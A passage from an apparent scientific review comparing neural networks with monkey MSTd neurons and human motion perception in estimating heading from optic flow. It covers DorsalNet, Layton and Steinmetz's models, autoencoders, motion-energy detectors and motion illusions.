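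A network's final layer could have one unit that computes heading from the global averages and another that computes it from parallax, with an output that copies the first unit and ignores the second. In the earlier example with dots at 4 m and 8 m and a yaw of 0.05 rad/s, a probe could recover the heading perfectly from the second unit, even though the network's answer would be 18° off.

To find out which unit the output uses, the experimenter has to change the units' activity. Setting the first unit to zero would ruin the heading estimate, while setting the second to zero would leave it unchanged. Zeroing a unit can also push later layers into a state that never occurred in training, and some of the error may come from that disruption. A less disruptive method is to replace the unit's activity with its value for another flow field and check whether the estimate moves to that field's heading.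 With either method, if several units carry a cue, changing one of them may have little effect, so a small effect does not prove that the network ignores the cue.

A probe also needs a baseline, because some quantities can be read directly from the input. When the scene is a frontal wall, the flow equation is linear in the three rotation rates and in translation divided by depth. A fixed weighted sum of the input therefore gives the yaw exactly, however far away the wall is. A probe that finds yaw in a hidden layer on such fields may only be recovering what was already readable from the input. The heading angle is harder to read because it depends on the ratio of two components of translation.

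### Two ways to compare units with neurons

One way to compare the units with neurons is to check whether the two populations have the same distributions of preferred headings, tuning widths and HTI values. The other is to predict the responses of individual neurons. The experimenter gives the network the stimuli the animal saw, fits a weighted sum of unit activity to each neuron's response, and tests the prediction on other stimuli.

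These comparisons can give conflicting results for the same network. For example, a neuron with cosine tuning might prefer motion to the right, while a network might have only two kinds of unit, which prefer headings 45° and 135° to the right of straight ahead. Summing the responses of the two kinds gives exactly the neuron's tuning, so the prediction would be perfect even though no unit in the network shares the neuron's preference.

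### A network trained on simulated flights

DorsalNet is the main evidence that training for self-motion produces brain-like units. Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021), in *Your head is there to move you around*, trained it on simulated video to predict an agent's self-motion. The 39,645 clips came from a drone simulator, and each lasted a third of a second (ten frames of 112 × 112 pixels). The camera moved at up to 3 m/s, between 1.4 and 2 m above the ground. Its headings clustered around straight ahead, with a horizontal spread of about 42°, and its left-right turning rate had a standard deviation of 30°/s. The network's filters span several frames as well as an area of the image, so even a unit in the first layer can respond to movement.

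Mineault and colleagues found motion representations in the network like those of three areas along the monkey's dorsal stream: V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex; MT, whose neurons respond to local direction and speed; and MST, which includes MSTd. The representation changed mostly in the early stages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between responses was 0 for the first two stages and 0.97 for the third and fourth. The last stage was less similar to the third, at 0.65.

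DorsalNet was also tested on how well it predicts the responses of recorded neurons, measured by a normalised correlation. It scored 0.36 and 0.37 on two sets of V1 recordings, 0.25 and 0.38 on two sets from MT, and 0.45 on MST. MotionNet, an earlier motion network, scored 0.44 on MST with the same fitting method, and the uncertainty on each score was about 0.05. With a different fitting method, DorsalNet scored 0.47 and MotionNet 0.36. DorsalNet's lead over MotionNet therefore depends on how units are mapped to neurons.

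Its lead over networks trained to recognise human actions matters more to the argument. Mineault and colleagues report that these networks could not explain responses in the dorsal stream, although their training videos were naturalistic and full of moving objects. Motion in the training data is therefore not enough by itself to produce units that respond like dorsal-stream neurons.

The self-motion labels may not have been necessary either. Mineault and colleagues also trained networks without labels, by having them learn to predict their own later representations of a video. The first-layer filters became selective for the orientation of edges but not their direction of movement when the networks were trained on action videos, and for both when they were trained on the simulated flights. Singer, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing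 along the visual pathway*, likewise found that a model trained only to predict future input reproduces how tuning changes across at least two levels of the visual system. So direction-selective units don't show that a network was trained to estimate self-motion, let alone that it uses a particular heading cue.

Mineault and colleagues also correlated the error in estimating each part of self-motion, including heading, with how well the same layer predicted neurons' responses, across networks and layers. A negative correlation means that layers with lower error tended to predict the responses better.

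| Part of self-motion | V1 | MT | MST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading, horizontal | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Heading, vertical | 0.13 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rotation, horizontal | −0.54 | −0.64 | −0.69 |
| Rotation, vertical | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Speed | −0.12 | −0.40 | −0.13 |

Layers that match MST more closely give better estimates of how fast the camera is turning, but not of where it is going. Turning at 30°/s sweeps the whole image along, so measuring local motion accurately is nearly enough to estimate the turning speed. To estimate heading, the network must separate translation from that sweep. The missing correlation with heading could also mean that heading was hard to read from all the layers, which would leave little variation to correlate. Either way, the results support the conclusion that brain-like units measure motion well, but not that they recover heading well. The conference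 abstract *Do CNNs Trained on Self-Motion Videos Develop Sensitivity to 1st- and 3rd-order Motion?* attributes DorsalNet's measurement of motion to motion energy.

### Accurate networks and a less accurate model

Layton and Steinmetz gave their networks flow vectors as input, so the networks did not have to learn to detect motion. They trained a convolutional network and several variants on the wall and ground fields described earlier. On the test fields, the convolutional network had a mean absolute error of 5.5° for translation and 0.2°/s for rotation.

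The errors behind the translation average vary widely. The mean squared error was 236.9, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 15.4°, so a minority of large errors must contribute much of the total squared error. Heading has little effect on some of the flow fields. At 0.5 m/s, with a wall 32 m away, translation moves the centre of the image at no more than 0.016 rad/s, while a turn of 10°/s can move it eleven times as fast.

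One variant had the same kind of layers, but only its first hidden layer and output layer could have negative weights. Its errors were much larger, especially for backward headings, probably because the layers in between could add signals but not subtract them. Correcting for rotation requires subtracting either a neighbouring flow vector or an estimated yaw. However, the networks also differed in depth, which confounds the comparison. Layton and Steinmetz searched for the best architecture separately for each variant, and the restricted network ended up with two fully connected layers while the unrestricted one had five.

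Their other model did not train on heading at all. It came from Beyeler and colleagues, who had shown that it reproduces many properties of MSTd neurons. Its first stage resembles MT and has 9,000 units, one for each combination of 8 directions, 5 speeds and 225 positions. If $A$ is the table of their responses to all the training fields, non-negative matrix factorisation looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

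$$A \approx HW, \qquad H \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each row of $W$ is a pattern of MT activity, and $H$ gives the amount of each pattern in each flow field. Because no entry in $W$ or $H$ can be negative, the model builds every field by adding patterns. Layton and Steinmetz fitted 64 patterns 14 times from different random starts and treated the resulting 896 patterns as model MSTd units. They then estimated heading with a linear regression on the units' activity. Its errors on the test fields were about twice those of the restricted networks.

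Yet this model matched MSTd best in almost every analysis. Like MSTd neurons, its units mostly had a single peak in their rotation tuning, and few preferred forward or backward motion. The units of the accurate network often had several peaks, and many preferred backward motion. They were also most sensitive to changes in heading around straight back, whereas most MSTd neurons were most sensitive around straight ahead.

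The ranking is less one-sided on other measures. The median HTI was 0.53 in the convolutional network and 0.55 in the matrix model, against a mean of 0.48 in the neurons. The convolutional network even ranks higher on the share of units that prefer a heading within 30° of each axis. The last two rows of the table are calculated for randomly spread preferences, the first without measurement bias and the second for broadly tuned units on the equal-step grid.

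| | Left–right | Forward–backward | Up–down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTd neurons | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Convolutional network | 13% | 8% | 25% |
| Same type, non-negative weights | 42% | 3% | 36% |
| Matrix model | 7% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Random preferences | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Random preferences, equal-step grid | 7% | 7% | 35% |

The close match in the second row is therefore weak evidence of a shared organisation, since random preferences measured on this grid would produce a fairly similar result. The grid could also partly explain the many vertical preferences in the models. Comparing them with the neurons' preferences is fair only if the monkeys saw directions spaced the same way.

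Some of the distributions of heading preferences are based on very few units. Only 7% of the convolutional network's units never responded to any test field, but 94% were silent in the network without convolution, which left 86 units to analyze. The variant with both non-negative weights and a penalty on large weights had 27. With so few units, training from another random start might have produced a quite different distribution.

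### Why the matrix model's error almost vanished

Beyeler and colleagues reported errors of about 5° for translation and 1°/s for rotation with the matrix model, much lower than Layton and Steinmetz found. The earlier test used either pure translation within 45° of straight ahead or pure rotation without roll. When Layton and Steinmetz repeated that test, the matrix model and the networks all had errors of a few degrees or less, and the extra error from non-negative weights largely disappeared.

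They attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. The structure of the model shows more exactly what was difficult. For a new field, the model multiplies MT activity by fixed weights and adds, and the regression then does the same again. Each MT unit sees one flow arrow, so the final estimate has the form

$$\hat{\theta} = b + \sum_i g_i(\dot{x}_i, \dot{y}_i)$$

where the contribution $g_i$ depends only on the arrow at position $i$. Without rotation, this is good enough, because each arrow's direction is evidence of the heading whatever the depth, and the model can add that evidence up.

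With rotation, an arrow pointing left may come from a rightward heading or a rightward turn, and only the other arrows can show which. In the formula, changing one arrow shifts the estimate by the same amount whatever the others are. The model therefore cannot use parallax, which requires the contribution of one arrow to depend on another, and it cannot divide the mean flow by the mean divergence. More patterns would not remove this limit, and Layton and Steinmetz found that using several hundred patterns instead of 64 did not solve the problem.

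Two features of the test also helped. Layton and Steinmetz kept the model's patterns but fitted new regressions to each simple set, for both the model and the networks, so the decoder never had to handle translation and rotation together. The narrow range of headings also avoided the discontinuity at ±180°, where headings of 179° and −179° produce almost the same flow but have labels 358° apart. A plain regression fitted to the full range tends to predict a heading near 0° for both, which is the opposite direction. The networks' training error accounted for this wrap-around.

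A control with principal component analysis (PCA) supports this explanation. PCA also compresses the MT activity into 64 patterns, but it allows negative values. Its mean error was 0.16° for pure translation, but on the combined fields its root-mean-square error for translation was about 70°, not much better than the roughly 82° from always answering "straight ahead". The failure is therefore consistent with the linear path from local motion to the answer that both methods share, and does not come from non-negativity or sparse activity.

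### Learning to reconstruct the flow

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, so it needs no heading labels. In Layton (2026), *What Do Deep Neural Networks Reveal About the Neural Mechanisms of Self-Motion Perception?*, networks optimised to estimate self-motion accurately correspond weakly to MSTd, and autoencoders that reconstruct motion signals do so more strongly. Layton suggests that the brain may favour an efficient representation over an accurate one. This agrees with the result for the matrix model, which also reconstructs its input, but both results come from the same laboratory.

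Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023) provide independent support in *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*. They simulated retinal flow for an observer who moves through a scene while looking at a fixed point, sometimes with an independently moving object in view. Eleven numbers determine each flow field, including those for the observer's motion, the fixation point, and the object's position and velocity. Their model is a variational autoencoder, which represents each input by a range of likely codes instead of a single code. Training minimises the error in the reconstructed flow plus a penalty on codes that deviate from an expected distribution. The code has 420 variables in 21 groups across three spatial scales, and each group depends on the groups before it.

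After training, Vafaii and colleagues used linear regression to estimate the eleven numbers from each model's code. The estimates from the hierarchical model were good for all eleven. An ordinary variational autoencoder also reconstructed the flow well, but regression could not recover the object's position and velocity from its code. In the hierarchical model, self-motion was encoded mostly in the groups at the finest scale, and the object mostly in those at the coarsest.

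They argue that the model must subtract the flow due to self-motion to find the object's own motion. The regression shows that both can be decoded, but it doesn't show how the model separated them. They also shuffled each code variable and measured how much worse the regression became. This identifies the variables the regression needs, but the reconstruction could depend on others.

When an observer holds fixation, as in the simulated gaze, the still point in the flow field marks the direction of gaze, not the heading. A code from which heading can be read on these fields must therefore contain more than the still point's location. The extra information could be the curl around the fixated point or another regularity of steady fixation, because the eye's rotation in these fields always depends on the observer's motion and gaze. Adding an unrelated rotation would show whether the model can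 handle rotation in general.

Vafaii and colleagues then predicted recordings from monkey MT and report that their model performed twice as well as the previous best, DorsalNet. Vafaii's thesis, *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function with Generative Modeling* (2023), argues that both the hierarchy and the probabilistic code were critical. Learning to reconstruct flow can therefore produce a better match than learning to estimate self-motion from video, at least in MT. However, MT neurons respond to motion in a small part of the view, so this result is only weak evidence about heading. The two models also differ in input, architecture and training scenes.

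### Training on more natural movement

In Lyon and Layton's comparison, networks trained on flow from realistic scenes (a simulated warehouse and outdoor settings) matched MSTd better than those trained on dot displays. The match also improved, particularly in preferred headings, when the self-motion used in training followed natural statistics from infants and their mothers instead of a uniform distribution. The natural flow contains more expansion than contraction.

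This weakens the conclusion that greater accuracy does not make a network more brain-like. The training fields in the 2024 experiments contained as much backward as forward motion, unlike what any walking animal experiences. That choice could have caused some of the mismatch with MSTd. Lyon and Layton's conference abstract gives no figures, so we don't know how large the improvement was or whether the accurate networks became as similar to MSTd as the matrix model.

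Natural statistics also make it more useful for a network to take the shortcut of biasing its estimates toward the most common heading, and its units may come to prefer common headings. A better match to MSTd would then reflect similar movement histories in the network and the animal, and would not show whether the network recovers heading from the flow.

Real retinal motion also differs from camera motion because the head bobs and sways with each step, and the eyes turn to hold a point still, then jump to a new one in movements called saccades. In *A deep learning model of self-motion using gaze-centered image sequences*, Powell, Oh and Hayhoe (2025) trained a network similar to DorsalNet on video centred on the gaze of one person walking through virtual environments. The network learned to estimate the head's translation and rotation well despite the saccades, and developed tuning to speed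 and direction similar to that of MT and MST.

Powell and colleagues take this to mean that retinal flow contains enough information to estimate momentary heading. The centred gaze again makes the uncorrected still point useless, which supports that interpretation. But the network received images, so it could have used the scene's appearance as well as the flow, and the regular rhythm of one person's steps may have made some head movements predictable. Their conference abstract reports no test that separates these sources.

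### Do the two conclusions conflict?

Mineault and colleagues found that self-motion training gave a better match than action recognition, and Layton and Steinmetz found that reconstruction gave a better match than self-motion training. These results are compatible, and together they suggest that reconstruction matches best, followed by self-motion training and then action recognition. Vafaii and colleagues found that a model that reconstructs flow beats DorsalNet, which is consistent with this order.

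The inputs and measures differ as well. DorsalNet receives pixels and has to develop motion detectors, which accounts for much of its resemblance to V1 and MT. A network that receives flow vectors doesn't need to develop them, so its comparison with MSTd concerns the processing that follows motion detection. It is also easier for a network to predict individual neurons than to match their distribution of preferences, because the fitted weights can combine units with the wrong preferences into one with the right preference. An excess of units that prefer backward motion makes the match between distributions much worse, but may not make the predictions of individual neurons less accurate.

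These differences could explain the whole disagreement, but this has not been tested. To settle the question, researchers could train the same architecture on the same natural flow, once to estimate self-motion and once to reconstruct the input, and apply both measures to each network. The evidence so far suggests that training on self-motion video helps a network develop brain-like motion detectors, but that a network can reach high accuracy on combined translation and rotation without developing the tuning of MSTd.

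### What the tuning implies about the cue

A match to MSTd would be informative about cues if MSTd neurons had already separated translation from rotation, but one tuning measure gives reason to doubt that they have. In most MSTd neurons, the preferred direction of translation is about 90° from the preferred axis of rotation. A unit that simply responds to leftward image motion, without distinguishing moving right from turning right, would show the same pattern, because it would prefer rightward translation and rightward yaw, and the axis of yaw is vertical.

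Most of the models in Layton and Steinmetz's comparison also have a median difference near 90°. Randomly chosen pairs of directions have the same median, so the median alone cannot show that a network combines translation and rotation in this way. A clear peak in the distribution is better evidence. The matrix model has one, though it is wider than the neurons' peak. However, this model fails when translation and rotation occur together, so brain-like tuning on this measure does not guarantee that a network can correct for rotation.

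The first layer of the convolutional network measures local direction, as MT does. Its filters cover 2 × 2 arrows, or about 12° of the view. Layton and Steinmetz tested whether any of them detected the still point at the centre of expanding, contracting and rotating patterns. None of the 20 filters they show did. Each responded most at the edge of the pattern, wherever the flow had one particular direction. A filter that measured divergence would have responded about equally across an evenly expanding pattern. Later layers could still combine these local measurements into a global average, a template for each heading or a difference between neighbouring arrows.

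Measuring tuning curves with rotation present could distinguish these possibilities. Layton and Steinmetz measured translation and rotation tuning on separate sets of fields, so a unit that encodes heading and one that encodes uncorrected expansion could have identical curves. For example, either unit might prefer straight ahead during pure translation. If the observer then moves forward at 1 m/s while yawing rightward at 0.05 rad/s, the preferred heading of a unit that responds to uncorrected expansion will shift to about 11° left in front of a wall at 4 m, and to about 22° left at 8 m. A unit that encodes heading will still prefer straight ahead at both distances. Repeating the measurement with dots at mixed depths would show whether the unit benefits from parallax, and replacing its activity with its activity from another field would show whether the network's output depends on it.

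## Do networks that start from pixels measure motion as people do?

The networks that Layton and his colleagues tested received flow vectors calculated from the flow equation, so every vector was correct until the experimenters disturbed it. A network that takes video receives only the brightness or colour of each pixel in each frame, so it has to measure image motion before it can use any property of the flow. A video can also contain more than one motion in the same place.

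When a speckled ball moves right across a screen while the speckles on its surface drift left, most of the light and dark inside its outline moves left. A system that measures motion energy, the motion of patterns of light and dark, will mostly register leftward motion, while one that tracks features will find the ball's boundary in each frame and register rightward motion.

*Sensation & Perception* (Oxford University Press) describes a classification of motion by the vision scientists Lu and Sperling. First-order motion is the motion energy of changes in brightness. In second-order motion, the moving pattern is a difference in something like contrast, and the visual system has to transform the image before it can extract motion energy. Third-order motion comes from feature tracking.

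### How a motion-energy detector works

*Motion Perception Human Psychophysics* (2013) describes a detector that squares the outputs of two filters, one shaped like a sine wave and one like a cosine, and adds the squares. Two frames are enough to show the principle. Suppose stripes with wavelength $\lambda$ move right by a distance $d$ between the frames. Let $C_1$ and $S_1$ measure how well the first frame matches a cosine and a sine pattern of the same wavelength, and let $C_2$ and $S_2$ do the same for the second. If the stripes start at phase $\varphi$, then $C_1 = \cos\varphi$ and $S_1 = \sin\varphi$, and the second pair has the phase $\varphi + \delta$, where $\delta = 2\pi d/\lambda$. The rightward and leftward energies are

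$$E_R = (C_1 + S_2)^2 + (S_1 - C_2)^2 = 2 + 2\sin\delta$$

$$E_L = (C_1 - S_2)^2 + (S_1 + C_2)^2 = 2 - 2\sin\delta$$

and their difference is $4\sin\delta$. The starting phase has dropped out, so the detector responds in the same way wherever the stripes happen to be. At no point does it identify a particular stripe and look for it in the next frame.

The detector can therefore get the direction wrong. A rightward step of a quarter of a wavelength gives the strongest rightward response. A step of half a wavelength gives no response, and a step of three quarters gives a leftward one, because the second frame looks the same as after a quarter-wavelength step left. If black and white also swap between the frames, $C_2$ and $S_2$ change sign and the difference becomes $-4\sin\delta$, so stripes that take a small step right produce leftward energy. People also see this reversed motion, called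 reverse-phi, and *Motion Perception Human Psychophysics* attributes it to the motion energy in the display.

People do not always rely on motion energy, though. Lu and Sperling (1999) also studied reversed displays made from changes in texture contrast. In central vision, at rates below 3 to 4 Hz, the visible forward movement of a salient figure dominated the motion of the texture contrast.

### Following a group of textured objects

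Zhu and Warren, at Brown University, tested which motion people use when they walk. They asked participants to follow a group of textured objects and briefly changed the objects' heading or speed. *The visual coupling between neighbours explains local interactions underlying human 'flocking'* describes a similar procedure from the same laboratory, in which the participant walks behind a crowd of virtual people moving at 1 m/s. After five seconds, some or all of the crowd turn 10° left or right, and the display continues for another seven seconds.

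In Zhu and Warren's "Same" condition, the texture on each object moved in the same direction as the object's boundary, and in the "Opposite" condition it moved the other way. The results appear in two conference abstracts on networks, *Do CNNs Trained on Self-Motion Videos Develop Sensitivity to 1st- and 3rd-order Motion?* (Zhu, Serre and Warren, 2024) and *Comparing a Dual-stream Architecture with Single-stream CNNs to Simulate Vision in Locomotor Control* (Zhu, Serre and Warren, 2025). Neither abstract gives the number of participants or the size of their responses.

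Participants mostly followed the boundaries. The texture influenced them only weakly, and only when its motion was coherent. When the texture jumped by very small or very large steps, their responses in the two conditions did not differ significantly. Motion energy would behave this way because $\sin\delta$ is close to zero for a very small step. For a large step, $\sin\delta$ has opposite signs for different wavelengths in the texture, so their contributions tend to cancel.

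Blurring the boundaries weakened people's responses in the Opposite condition but not in the Same condition. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people combine feature tracking and motion energy, each with its own weight. For an example with invented weights, suppose the boundaries turn 10° right, the texture indicates 10° right or 10° left, and the response is the weighted sum of the two.

| Boundary weight and texture weight | Same | Opposite | Gap |
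|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp boundary: 0.9 and 0.1 | 10° | 8° | 2° |
| Blurred, texture gains what the boundary loses: 0.7 and 0.3 | 10° | 4° | 6° |
| Blurred, texture gains nothing: 0.7 and 0.1 | 8° | 6° | 2° |

People's responses changed as in the second row. They apparently give the texture more weight as the boundary becomes less reliable, much as the observers in Niehorster and colleagues' study weighted form and motion by reliability. In the third row, both responses fall and the gap stays the same.

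### DorsalNet on the same displays

The 2024 study tested DorsalNet, the network that learned to estimate self-motion from simulated drone flights, on three displays from the human experiments. In the control display, neither people nor the network responded differently in the Same and Opposite conditions, and both responded more strongly when more objects moved (p < 0.01 for each). In the texture-displacement display, both responded more in the Same condition if the texture moved coherently (p < 0.01), and neither showed a difference if the steps were too small or too large. In the blurred display, the gap between the conditions widened for people (p < 0.01) but not for DorsalNet. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network has developed a motion-energy mechanism but not feature tracking.

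The first two displays are weak evidence that DorsalNet measures motion as people do. A sharp boundary between a light object and a dark background is a pattern of light and dark, so it produces motion energy in the direction the object moves. A network can therefore follow boundaries without tracking them as features. Agreement about which differences are significant also does not show that the differences are similar in size.

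The task also differs from the heading tasks in the earlier sections. DorsalNet learned to estimate the motion of a camera, while these displays show a change in the heading of other objects. A network that attributes image motion to the camera could treat a group drifting right as evidence that the camera is moving or turning left. DorsalNet's output on these displays therefore shows how strongly the group's motion affects it, not how well it estimates the camera's heading. The human response is a change in walking, and a person can turn with a group while still judging their own heading accurately.

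### Networks trained on moving objects

The 2025 study came closer to the human task. Zhu and colleagues further trained five pretrained networks to estimate the heading and speed of a group of objects from 12-frame videos with various backgrounds. Four were single-stream 3D convolutional networks, whose filters extend over several frames: MC3, R(2+1)D, R3D and DorsalNet. The fifth, SlowFast, has two streams, one with fine spatial detail that responds to slow changes and one with coarse spatial detail that responds to fast changes. For comparison, they included a motion-energy model that Nishimoto and Gallant developed from neurophysiology. They then tested all six on the reverse-phi displays from the human experiments.

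As the boundaries became more blurred, the average heading estimates of the four single-stream networks and the motion-energy model fell in both conditions (F values from 16.45 to 96.00, with 2 and 594 degrees of freedom, which implies three levels of blur; p < 0.0001 throughout). These F values imply that blur accounted for 5% to 24% of the variation in the estimates, leaving aside any other factors in the analysis. People's responses had stayed as strong in the Same condition, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that the single-stream networks work like motion-energy detectors. SlowFast did not show the widening gap that people showed either.

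The third row of the table predicts a fall in both conditions. This also fits the 2024 result, since equal falls would leave the gap unchanged. But a network could also produce this fall by shifting its estimates toward the average training heading as the objects become less clear. If that average is straight ahead, the estimates will shrink in both conditions, whichever motion the network measures. A better test would show boundary motion and texture motion separately. An untextured object moving across a plain background has only boundary motion, and a texture that drifts behind a stationary window has only texture motion.

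The training videos may also have contributed to the failure. Their textures were attached to the objects, so texture and boundary always moved together, and training did not reward a network for following the boundary rather than the texture. Geirhos and colleagues' training pictures similarly did not favour the shape of a star over its location. Zhu and colleagues suggest changing the architecture instead, by adding recurrent connections that could carry a feature's identity from one moment to the next. A useful control would be to add objects with independently moving textures to the training set. If a single-stream network then followed the boundaries, the architecture would not have been the obstacle.

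*Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines*, by Linsley, Malik and colleagues, introduced PathTracker, a task that tests tracking without any conflict between texture and boundary. The viewer has to follow one object among others that look identical, so they cannot find it again from its appearance alone and have to use its path. People learn the task easily and can still do it when the displays change systematically. Comparing recurrent and single-stream networks on PathTracker would test the suggestion about architecture more directly than blurring does.

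Motion energy is a real motion signal, not in itself a shortcut cue. When a camera moves through a stationary scene, the textures are fixed to the surfaces, so motion energy and feature tracking normally agree. A network could measure motion energy accurately and then find the focus of expansion (FOE) or use parallax, while another could track features perfectly and then average their velocities. The two studies therefore concern what a network measures and provide little evidence about which heading cue it computes from those measurements.

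### Inside networks that compute flow

Engineers also train networks to output the flow field itself, which makes the motion measurement easier to inspect. An early network of this kind, FlowNetS, takes two frames and estimates a velocity for every part of the image. In *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?*, de Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon (2020) tested FlowNetS with a method used when recording from animal neurons. They showed the network images of drifting stripes that varied in width, orientation, speed and phase, and recorded which stripes each filter responded to most.

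In the deepest layer before the network begins to build its flow estimate, 592 of the 1,024 filters responded to the stripes. Gabor filters described most of these responses well. A Gabor filter is a drifting wave limited in space and time, so it is a local version of the sine and cosine patterns in the calculation above. Using other patterns, de Jong and colleagues also found filters that respond to expansion and rotation. A filter for expansion would help in estimating heading, although FlowNetS was not trained to estimate heading.

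The preferred stripe width clustered around 200 pixels, and de Jong and colleagues give two possible reasons. The training set contained about 22,000 image pairs showing chairs moving over photographs, and the chairs averaged 200 pixels across. Each filter also covers an area about 384 pixels wide, and half of that width is 192 pixels, which is close to the preferred width. Retraining with smaller chairs would distinguish between these explanations. If the preferred width followed the size of the chairs, even the motion measurement, which comes before any estimate of heading, would depend on the objects in the training set.

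These results show that training a network to compute flow can produce the filters a motion-energy detector starts with, but not that the network squares and adds pairs of them. Also, long stripes have no object boundary that a network could track.

### Seeing motion in a still picture

Networks that measure real motion equally well can respond differently to motion illusions. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested ten motion models on Rotating Snakes, a still picture of rings made of repeating steps of light and dark. Most people see the rings turn, especially after a small eye movement or a blink. The researchers made grey, blue–yellow and red–green versions that most people see turning counterclockwise. As controls, they rearranged the steps within each repeating unit, which removes the illusion.

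The researchers showed each model the picture in four ways: unchanged, appearing suddenly after a blank, and shifted diagonally by a small or a large amount to imitate an eye movement. They then compared the model's flow with real counterclockwise rotation, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for rotation in the opposite direction. Most models measured the real rotation of a control picture correctly, but most of their correlations for the illusion were close to zero. DorsalNet, for which the researchers had trained a linear decoder to produce flow, gave noisy and irregular flow.

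The measure may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A uniform shift doesn't add to the agreement with a rotation about the centre of the picture, but it increases the total flow, which lowers the correlation. A model that correctly measured the imposed shift and added a perfect illusory rotation would score 0.71 if the two were equally strong, and only 0.10 if the shift were ten times as strong. The target is still reasonable, because people see the rotation after the eye movement, not during it. The comparison with control pictures also helps, since they receive the same shifts.

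The model that came closest to human perception, called Dual, combines a motion-energy channel with a channel for higher-order image features over several recurrent steps. After small shifts, its flow partly agreed with what people see for the grey and blue–yellow pictures, but not for the controls. For the red–green picture, it often gave the opposite rotation. Flow decoded from the motion-energy channel alone showed almost no rotation, even after the recurrent steps. Adding the other channel produced some rotation, and recurrence strengthened it.

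Dual's match with people also depended on its training data. The match largely disappeared when Rosario and colleagues retrained Dual without untextured objects or objects made of non-diffuse materials, such as shiny ones. An untextured object gives a network little to use except the motion of its boundary, and a reflection can slide over a surface in a different direction from the object. Both kinds of object therefore teach a network to separate an object's motion from that of the pattern on it, which Zhu and colleagues' training videos did not. The architecture also contributed, since two other models retrained on the full dataset still matched people less well than Dual did.

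All retrained versions of Dual measured real rotation accurately, with or without either channel. Low error on ordinary motion therefore does not show how a network measures it.

Motion energy alone can account for some human errors. In the Ouchi illusion, a central patch appears to slide against a surround with a different orientation. Dual and another model with a motion-energy stage both gave different motions for the patch and the surround. *Neural networks reveal candidate computational mechanisms underlying anomalous motion illusions* (Cheng, Rosario and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, draws the same contrast between the two illusions from a comparison of ten models. It is not independent confirmation, because it comes from the same four researchers. Dual's success is still closer to second-order motion than to feature tracking in Lu and Sperling's sense, because its second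 channel extracts features and then applies motion-energy filters to them. Neither study tested whether Dual follows a blurred boundary as people do.

### What an error in measured motion does to heading

The effect on heading depends on how the error varies across the image. Motion energy grows with contrast, so a network might underestimate speed in dim or hazy scenes. If it underestimates all velocities by 20%, its heading estimate need not change, because the flow vectors keep their directions and the mean flow and mean divergence shrink by the same factor. The same is true if the observer is turning, because the flow then matches that of an observer who moves and turns 20% more slowly.

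An error on one side of the view is more serious. If the right half of the wall at 4 m is in shadow and the network measures only half the speed there, the measured arrows without rotation are the same as for the earlier wall with its right half at 8 m. For a heading of 10° right, the global averages therefore again give 18.9°, while the FOE stays at 10°.

Adding the same false velocity everywhere does move the FOE. If the measured horizontal velocity is too high by $e$, with rightward positive, then for a frontal wall

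$$\dot{x} = \frac{T_z}{Z}\left[x - \left(x_F - \frac{eZ}{T_z}\right)\right]$$

At 1 m/s, a false leftward velocity of 0.02 rad/s changes the apparent heading from 10° to 14.4° if the wall is at 4 m, and to 18.6° if it is at 8 m. The error resembles uncorrected yaw, and parallax removes it in the same way if near and far points have the same false velocity. Parallax does not remove it if the error varies with depth, for example because distant surfaces have less contrast.

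Motion energy can also reverse direction where the image moves fast. For example, if a camera films a wall 4 m away at 30 frames per second, and the wall has vertical stripes that repeat every 6.4 cm, the stripes' wavelength in the image is 0.016. Any part of the image moving faster than 0.24 rad/s then shifts by more than half a wavelength per frame. With a heading of 10° right and a 90° view, this happens only in a strip along the left edge, about 11% of the width, where a detector tuned to the stripes registers rightward motion instead of leftward. The global averages then give a heading of about 2° left, if they exclude the jump at the strip's border. The flow near the FOE remains correct because it is slow. Real walls usually have coarser patterns too, which a network could use to resolve the ambiguity, and feature tracking could avoid it by following the edge of the wall.

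Objects with moving textures affect the heading estimate even if the network measures the rest of the scene perfectly. Suppose an untextured patch in the middle of the view covers a tenth of it and moves right at 0.1 rad/s. If that motion is counted over the whole patch, the global averages give a heading of 7.5° instead of 10°. If the patch instead has a texture that moves left at 0.1 rad/s and the network measures the texture, they give 12.5°. The error of a rule that subtracts the flow at the patch's border also reverses direction between these two cases. The direction of the error therefore identifies the heading rule only if the experimenter knows which motion the network measured. Tests of moving objects should therefore begin with textures that move with the object.

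An error in heading can also distort the perceived motion of an object, because the observer then attributes the wrong part of the image motion to self-motion. Xing and Saunders (2022), in *Perception of object motion during self-motion*, asked people to judge both heading and object motion and reported correlated biases in the two judgements. A network with separate outputs for heading and object motion would allow the same comparison. If its output for the object in the example were leftward motion, the error would probably have begun in the motion measurement. If the output were rightward motion but the heading were still wrong, the error would more likely come from how the network combined the measurements.

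## Do networks trained on camera video use motion or the look of the scene?

Video from a moving camera contains both optic flow and the look of the scene. In most driving footage the camera points forward, the car follows the road and the horizon is level, so one frame is enough for a good guess at the heading. A low error on such footage therefore does not show that a network measures motion.

### How to tell motion from appearance

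One check is to train a second network of the same design on a single frame from each clip. Suppose the headings in a collection of road videos have a standard deviation of 2°, the single-frame network has a root-mean-square error of 1.2°, and the video network has one of 1.0°. The single-frame network then accounts for 64% of the variance in heading and the video network for 75%. The video network might still get all of its 75% from motion, but most of that accuracy is possible without motion, so these videos are a poor test of whether the network uses motion or the look of the scene.

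A network given several frames does not necessarily use the motion between them. In *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms to catch or follow a moving ball. In the two-dimensional tasks, agents that received the two latest images, or that had a memory, did barely better than agents that received one image. Replacing the earlier image with the difference between the two clearly improved performance, even though a network could compute that difference itself by subtraction. These were small networks that learned from rewards, and a larger one did learn motion features on some tasks.

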